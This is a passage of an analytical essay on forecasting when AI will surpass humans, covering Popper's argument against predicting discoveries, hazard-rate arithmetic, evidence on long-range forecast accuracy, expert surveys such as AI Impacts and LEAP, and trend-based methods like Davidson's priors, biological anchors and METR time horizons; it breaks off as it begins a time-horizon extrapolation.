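By analogy, it might be easier to say whether machines will have surpassed humans by 2500 than what AI will be able to do in 2035. But we can predict where the traveller will be only because we know that she has a destination, that a road leads there and that five hours are enough. The Technological Completion Conjecture, if true, supplies the equivalent of the destination and the road, but we still wouldn't know whether there is enough time before 2500.

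Bostrom illustrates the conjecture with sand poured into a large box. The way someone pours determines where the sand piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. The box may never fill, though, if each pour is half as large as the one before.

The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline, a weakness it shares with Marxist predictions of social change. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) reports that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin was confident that Marxism could predict the direction of social change, but not its timing, because Marxists did not claim to know how fast social processes move. If the predicted revolution failed to arrive, Bukharin could say that it was still on its way. People who say that machines will "eventually" surpass us can do the same, unless they give a probability that it will happen by some date, even a distant one.

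### Popper: nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that theories like Marx's were bound to fail, and that he could show this by logic alone. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument as it appears in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It begins:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
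2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concludes from this that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that trying to build one is misguided. He supports step 2 by remarking that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming of his day, but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

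If the argument works, it seems to cover machine intelligence, since surpassing people at everything will take knowledge that nobody has yet. But step 2 could be about what people will discover or about whether they will discover it. In 2020, nobody could have written out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having proved it, but someone could have given a 20% chance that a proof would appear by 2030 without knowing what it would contain. Popper's remark about tomorrow's knowledge applies only to the content of the proof.

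Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are mostly of this second kind. Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought capabilities are probably easier to forecast over the long term than the technical solutions behind them, because economic incentives are stronger for the capability. Customers want cheap computation and hardly care how the chip works. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, up from around 60. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the manufacturing methods that made it possible.

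Step 3 also needs more support, because something can depend on unpredictable events and still be predictable overall. For example, a thousand coin tosses will almost certainly give between 400 and 600 heads, even though nobody can predict each toss. If many different discoveries would each lead to machines that surpass us, a forecaster does not have to know which one will come first.

A defender of Popper could answer that we know the odds for coins but not for discoveries. I think this part of the argument still holds, and it weakens forecasts of when an event will happen more than forecasts of whether it will.

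Someone who doesn't know what is missing cannot tell whether it is one idea or ten. New knowledge could also count against the forecast if researchers discover an obstacle or a danger that persuades people to stop. The argument is much stronger for forecasts about the period after machines surpass humans, because predicting what the machines will invent would mean anticipating discoveries that no person could make.

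As McDonough notes, Popper conceded that his argument leaves room for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecast that HLMI has even odds of arriving by some date if AI research continues at its present scale has the same conditional form.

### The arithmetic of "whether" and "when"

The link between the two is the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Write $h_t$ for the hazard in year $t$. The chance of getting through that year without the event is $1-h_t$, and multiplying these chances gives the chance of getting through all the years up to year $n$. The event has happened by then in every other case:

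$$P(\text{by year } n) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-h_t)$$

With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of fifty years without the event is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the chance that it has happened by then is about 64%. After a hundred years it is 87%. Adding up the yearly chances would give 100% after fifty years, which is too high because it counts some cases more than once.

If the hazard starts at 2% but shrinks by 5% a year, to 1.9% in the second year and about 1.8% in the third, the chance that the event ever happens is only about 33%. Nearly all of that chance falls in the first fifty years, and the next thousand years add about two percentage points.

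A rival event can also keep the total below 100%. Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance that machines surpass humans and a 0.5% chance that something ends the research for good, such as extinction. The machines are four times as likely to come first, so the chance that they ever arrive is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.005} = 0.8$$

or 80%. The 0.5% is invented, but it lies between Leslie's and Rees's estimates of extinction risk, which come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. Those rates would make the answer about 97% and 74%.

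The table adds a case in which the hazard grows by 5% a year.

| Chance that the event has happened | Hazard grows 5% a year | Constant hazard | Constant hazard, with rival | Hazard shrinks 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| After 25 years | 62% | 40% | 38% | 25% |
| After 50 years | 99% | 64% | 57% | 31% |
| After 100 years | 100% | 87% | 74% | 33% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 80% | 33% |
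| Median | Year 21 | Year 35 | Year 39 | Never |

All four forecasters start with a 2% hazard, and their forecasts are still close after ten years. A decade without the event would therefore do little to show which of them was right, even though one expects it within about twenty years and another thinks it will probably never happen.

Anyone who says that machines will "eventually" surpass humans is assuming something about the hazard. With no rival event, the chance that this eventually happens is 100% only if the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit. A constant hazard meets this condition however small it is. At 0.01% a year, the event is certain to happen eventually, but the median wait is nearly 7,000 years.

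A shrinking hazard can meet the condition too, if it shrinks slowly enough. For example, a hazard of $1/(50+t)$ also starts at about 2%. The chance that the event has happened by year $n$ is then $n/(n+50)$, which is 50% after fifty years, 67% after a hundred and 95% after 950. This chance keeps climbing towards 100%, whereas with the hazard that shrinks by 5% a year it levels off at 33%.

The hazard might shrink because researchers have used up the easy ideas or the money, but it can also shrink because the forecaster has learned something. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that machines cannot surpass humans at all, and that if they can, the hazard is 4% a year. The forecaster's overall hazard for the first year is then 2%. Fifty years without success would be evidence that machines cannot surpass humans, and would lower the hazard to below 0.5%, even if research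 had gone on exactly as before. The total chance of success can never exceed the 50% chance the forecaster originally gave to its being possible.

The hazard for machine intelligence has clearly risen over the long run. It was practically zero when Butler wrote his letter in 1863, because there were no computers. It is much higher now that AI can do software tasks that take a skilled person days. Even after rising for a century, the hazard could still fall, and the formula cannot predict whether it will.

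### Why few old forecasts can be scored

One way to judge how far to trust a long-range forecast is to check how earlier ones turned out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Most existing arguments about long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes about a few impressive successes or embarrassing failures. Muehlhauser looked for systematic studies, commissioned another one, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

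Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at a game like chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it was wrong if the machine needed anything like general intelligence. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score against the actual figure of about 370.

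Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. Two sources for the true figure disagree substantially, and one of them counts people only from the age of 15.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. A high score means little without a comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, because a forecaster can do well by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies went back to check the forecasts.

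There is very little evidence to support confident claims that long-range forecasts are either good or bad. This also affects how much weight to give superforecasters' long-range forecasts, since most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made the term popular, concerned events only one to six months ahead.

### A test over 25 years

A few years later, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence. It reports how accurate people were when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked them, in 1988 and 1997, to forecast political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022.

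Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. The 1997 participants also estimated how likely borders were to change in 40 cases, through secession or a shift in the boundary between two states. Some participants specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

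Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Two simple rules served as benchmarks for the forecasters. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability of change, equal to the share of cases in which change actually occurred. That is an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known this share in advance.

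| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Always give the true average | Always predict no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

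Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years the forecasters beat both rules. The nuclear specialists did best. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

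This counts against a sweeping version of Popper's view. Explaining Popper, McDonough writes that one might predict the effect of an economic stimulus over the next few years, but not ten years ahead and certainly not fifty. That limit may hold for a stimulus, but some other events can be predicted further ahead.

The result is still modest. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". The samples were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) became nuclear powers during the period, so much of the specialists' lead depends on these few cases, although it remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb.

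The gap between the nuclear and border forecasts is probably more useful for thinking about AI. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had firmer science behind them, because the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession. Forecasts of machine intelligence draw on both kinds of knowledge. Computing hardware is relatively well understood, like bomb engineering, but the missing ideas in software and governments' future responses to AI are more like the causes of secession.

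Countries had also acquired nuclear weapons before, whereas machines have never surpassed humans across the board, and no amount of engineering knowledge removes that difference. The study included one question about an event with no relevant precedent since 1945, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, on average, against 13% and 18% for the generalists. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Nobody can tell from one outcome whether they judged the risk well or were lucky, and the same will be true of whoever makes the closest forecast about machine intelligence.

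The participants also gave forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead, and on these the two groups nearly agreed. The specialists gave a 40% chance of nuclear use within a century and the generalists 42%. As a rough check, the hazard formula with a constant hazard turns the specialists' 11% over 25 years into about 37% over a hundred, close to their answer. It turns the generalists' 18% into about 55%, well above theirs. The generalists may have expected the danger to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues found a general tendency to stay too close to the first estimate when the period gets longer.

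Combining several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most when they were forecasting 25 years ahead. At that distance, a simple average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method, perhaps because much of the disagreement was random error, which averaging cancels out. This is a good reason to ask many experts about machine intelligence instead of relying on the most famous one, although averaging cannot remove a mistake they all share.

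## What surveys of experts show

If many forecasts are better than one, it makes sense to survey the people who build AI. The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not yet been published when AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods appeared in October 2025. The dates below are from 2023 or earlier, so they are best read as a record of what respondents expected at the time.

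### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. A year earlier, they had surveyed 738 people from two of those venues. Both times they asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, would be feasible. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional.

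Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, which is lopsided with a long tail into the future. They then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't properly represent the view that HLMI may never come. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the researchers gave HLMI an 85% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half gave it 15%, the average would be 50%, even though no researcher's own median was 2047.

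| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The four venues added to the survey do not explain the shift, because the 2023 respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the rest. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

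Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, the expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later, while the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. The two sets of dates would presumably move together if researchers based their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for particular tasks.

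Survey respondents also estimated how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty years. So most of these researchers did not expect superintelligence to follow human-level machines almost at once, though they took the possibility seriously.

### Why two similar questions differ by about seventy years

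The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation have been more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, although they should nearly coincide because occupations are made up of tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later.

Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions that may matter. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that nothing badly disrupts science. This can explain at most part of the gap. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, while a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI gives HLMI a chance of about 30% by then. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to think there was about a two-in-three chance of science being badly disrupted within fourteen years.

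The other difference is what people had been thinking about just before they answered. Before the full automation question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate, such as midwifery, will probably choose a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". This seems the likelier explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking about HLMI after the same list of jobs.

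The later date isn't necessarily better. It makes sense to think about the hardest case when the question is about *every* job, but doing so may also encourage people to imagine engineers automating occupations one at a time, when a sufficiently general machine might learn many at once.

Most respondents probably had no date in mind before the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest may have worked out an answer on the spot, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. A change of wording moved the date by 69 years, more than five times as much as it moved in the most eventful year of the survey's history.

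Changes between surveys are therefore more informative than the dates themselves, since each wave used nearly the same wording and much of the error should cancel out. The survey also used a rougher third method, which extrapolated from researchers' estimates of how much of the way to human level their own area had come during their time in it. The median result was 19 more years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, although reaching human level in one area is much easier than reaching it in all of them.

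### LEAP's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel more recently, in the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available and affordable system that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work. It asked members for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does.

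The median expert gave 80% for the first question. For the second, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% for the first, and their median year for the second was 2047. The next two waves were about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health, wealth and happiness.

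It is tempting to report the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chances, multiply by the 80%:

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

So the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Since 50% is halfway between the last two figures, the unconditional median is about 2057. The answers also leave a 20% chance for "after 2100" and "never" combined.

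This arithmetic is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of different sets of answers. Suppose that a panel has three members:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Cleo | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 50%. The shortcut would be exact if ranking people by how sure they were that AGI is coming gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. The two rankings probably match to some extent, so 2057 may be roughly right.

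The question is also harder to answer because it depends on when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. They might take years to agree after a system has met the definition, or they might agree too early after a wave of excitement. Murphy and colleagues set LEAP up as a three-year survey, so anyone forecasting what its members will say in 2065 has to imagine a panel that may not exist then.

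LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, while the AI Impacts median for HLMI is 2047. LEAP's later date seems odd, because its AGI doesn't have to do any physical work, which should make it easier to achieve than HLMI, and its panel answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Its AGI also has to be on sale, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible, and the two surveys combined their answers differently. The difference in dates is therefore very weak evidence of how experts' views have changed.

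### Who answers, and how the question is put

About 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If they averaged 50% for HLMI by 2047 and the other 85% would have averaged 30%, the true figure for the whole group would be

$$0.15 \times 50\% + 0.85 \times 30\% = 33\%$$

Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying people to take part and saying little about the subject beforehand, so that the survey would not attract only people who were excited or worried about it. They also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large. Still, they could check only for differences they had data on, and they had no data on nonrespondents' views on HLMI.

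There is evidence that the date a survey arrives at depends on its mix of respondents. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

A self-selected sample can differ by much more. In 2025, AI Digest ran an online survey that, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, helps to track the outlook of the "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI soon takes over AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the survey's median date for HLMI as 2030. This survey also defined HLMI differently from the other, with an easier threshold of being better than humans at every *cognitive* task.

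The definition of AGI can vary even within a single publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's eighth wave compares AGI with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes it as outperforming "top human performance" on most non-physical work. These standards are very different in some occupations.

Experts' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for probabilities or years. AI Impacts asked half of its sample for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions ask for points on the same probability curve, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, in 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in 2040. The well-known estimate of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

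One possible reason is that respondents infer from each form what a reasonable answer looks like. A row of boxes ending at 50 years could make 50 years seem a natural timescale, while a box labelled "90%" could make respondents think they ought to be nearly certain by some date. The longer of these two figures was still below the 37 years from the combined 2022 survey, so the form of the question does not explain the shift towards earlier dates.

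Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that found an even larger effect, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question, and were much lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but they get hardly any feedback on long-range forecasts.

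### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 question

A LEAP question from 2025 shows how wording can mislead the people running a survey as well as those taking it. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The survey report then stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had not asked for this chance. It had asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match. A footnote in the report described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

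Suppose that an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, but doesn't fully trust the panel. In titotal's example, the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if not. The expert's probability that the panel will choose it is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

If the expert also expects an average of 80% of members to vote "rapid" in the first case and 15% in the second, the expected share of "rapid" votes is about 30%. The same belief about AI therefore gives 23%, 36% or 30%, depending on the question. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is the mean share of votes if the rule penalises squared errors, and the median if it penalises absolute errors.

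Few people would do this in the middle of a long survey, with a question three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The published 23% probably mixes answers to all three versions, and nobody can separate them now.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes because people may disagree by 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question would then have no agreed answer to score, whereas anyone can count votes. One of the researchers added that asking about the panel is useful when a respondent would call progress rapid whatever happened. The institute also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as fair.

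Scoring justifies asking about the panel, but not leaving out the direct question. titotal suggested asking both questions, which would have taken each respondent perhaps another minute.

A commenter on the post separately objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and no option described less progress. People offered three scenarios may treat the middle one as normal. By late 2026, the commenter's objection looks weaker for software than for robots, because AI can already do more than the half of day-long freelance software jobs described in the slow scenario.

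LEAP's AGI question is better because experts answer it with a probability. But they are estimating the chance that the panel will announce AGI. An expert who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and who thinks the panel has an 88% chance of recognising it if it does and a 10% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't, should answer about 80%. So some of the experts behind that median may be surer about AGI than their answers suggest.

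### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts could disagree about the future because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to measure which explains the disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, using slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 like LEAP's. This time participants gave the probability of each scenario, although again as a panel of experts would judge it. They then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario.

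The researchers measured how widely the growth forecasts were spread and divided the spread into four parts. For economists' forecasts of US growth up to 2030, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
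| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' disagreement comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all from different views of how fast AI will progress. Cunningham had earlier argued the opposite.

Economists disagree about AI, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement barely affects the growth forecasts because most of the economists didn't think AI would change growth much by 2030 in any scenario. Their median growth forecast was 3.3% a year with rapid progress and 2.5% overall. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth.

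The method also understates the disagreement about AI because the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. An economist confident of slow progress and one confident of moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about AI and disagreeing about the economy. The researchers also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the fitted curves were inconsistent. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

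The study is still useful for anyone who wants to know how AI will affect jobs and growth, since most of the uncertainty about those effects would remain even with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities. It is much less useful for judging when machines will surpass people, because experts who disagree about that are disagreeing about AI's abilities.

More information may not remove the disagreement between experts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Murphy and colleagues report that in LEAP's early waves, about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts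 and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty.

### Does building AI help anyone to date it?

AI researchers know which problems have resisted years of work and which only look hard, and they hear about results early. They have also seen the pace of their field change, and 60% of the 2023 respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. Grace and colleagues think this puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. The HLMI question also makes their task easier because it covers only what will be feasible, so they don't have to predict wars, adoption or consumer demand.

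However, knowing how something works is a different skill from judging how long it will take to build. An engineer can understand tunnels thoroughly and still finish one ten years late. Most AI researchers are also specialists, and expertise in image recognition may not help much in predicting when machines will do plumbing or run a company. The date also depends on investment and chip supply, which economists and industry analysts may understand better.

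Researchers have made large mistakes in forecasting even their own field. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI was solving such problems within three years of the survey.

Comparisons with skilled generalists don't settle the matter. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in a tournament on long-term risks, including AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Expertise apparently gave no general advantage or disadvantage over a few years. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*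 reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

That shared error is a reason not to give much weight to the two groups' close agreement on AGI, at 2050 and 2047. Superforecasters read what experts write, and the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other, so the two groups' forecasts are not independent. In the 25-year political forecasts, expertise helped more with nuclear weapons than with borders. Similarly, it probably helps more with forecasting the next model or chip than with forecasting HLMI, because nobody yet knows what engineering HLMI still needs, or whether it needs any.

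## How trends and models are turned into dates

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a year, but some forecasters publish their calculations, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Most of these calculations need a measurable quantity, its growth rate, and the level it must reach before machines count as having surpassed humans. The level is usually the hardest part to justify.

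### Counting the years of failure

One method doesn't require any measure of AI's abilities. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, and asks what probability this person should give to it arriving by 2036.

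Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

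The trouble is that the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson therefore uses a more general formula:

$$P(\text{success next year}) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $1/N$ is the chance of success in the very first year, and $v$ sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly uses $v = 1$ and favours $N = 300$. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of getting through 2036 without AGI is

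$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\dots\times\frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379} \approx 0.96$$

That leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in computing power or the research workforce instead of years gives higher probabilities. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines these versions, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The weakest assumption is the value of $N$. Davidson chose it by looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and called all the comparisons fairly weak. Values of $N$ from 1,000 down to 100 give probabilities from 1% to 9%.

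The formula also leaves out what AI can do. Six more years of failure, to the end of 2026, lower the yearly chance to 1/370 and the chance of AGI by 2036 to 2.6%. In those same years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, which by now matters far more. The calculation is still useful for showing that the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence against it, since sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

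### Comparing computers with brains

An older approach compares computers with brains. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to do the work of the retina, which engineers understood fairly well, and scaled the answer up to the size of the whole brain. He got about $10^{14}$ operations a second and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. In a paper from the same year, Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron and the firing rate, which gave about $10^{17}$. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

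The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. A single high-end AI chip now exceeds Moravec's figure, and a large data centre exceeds Bostrom's many times over. The assumption that the right software would soon follow was weak.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to deal with this by estimating the computation needed to *train* the software, since developers now produce it by training. Cotra's "biological anchors" ranged from the computation one human brain does while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations, to the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about $10^{41}$. Cotra combined these anchors with forecasts of prices and spending to get a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method assumes training computation is the biggest obstacle. The lowest and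 highest anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, so the date depended mostly on how much weight Cotra gave each one. By 2023, companies had trained AI with more computation than the lowest anchor. Forecasters can now directly measure what AI does, so they rarely use the anchors.

### METR's time horizons

The most influential measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates it:

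1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours. The hours are always human hours, and the model itself may finish much faster.

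When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time then fell to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, and 20 months passed between the first and last of these reports, so the doubling time averaged about four months.

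Turning this into a date takes one more step. Suppose the target is a task that would take a person a full work year of 2,000 hours:

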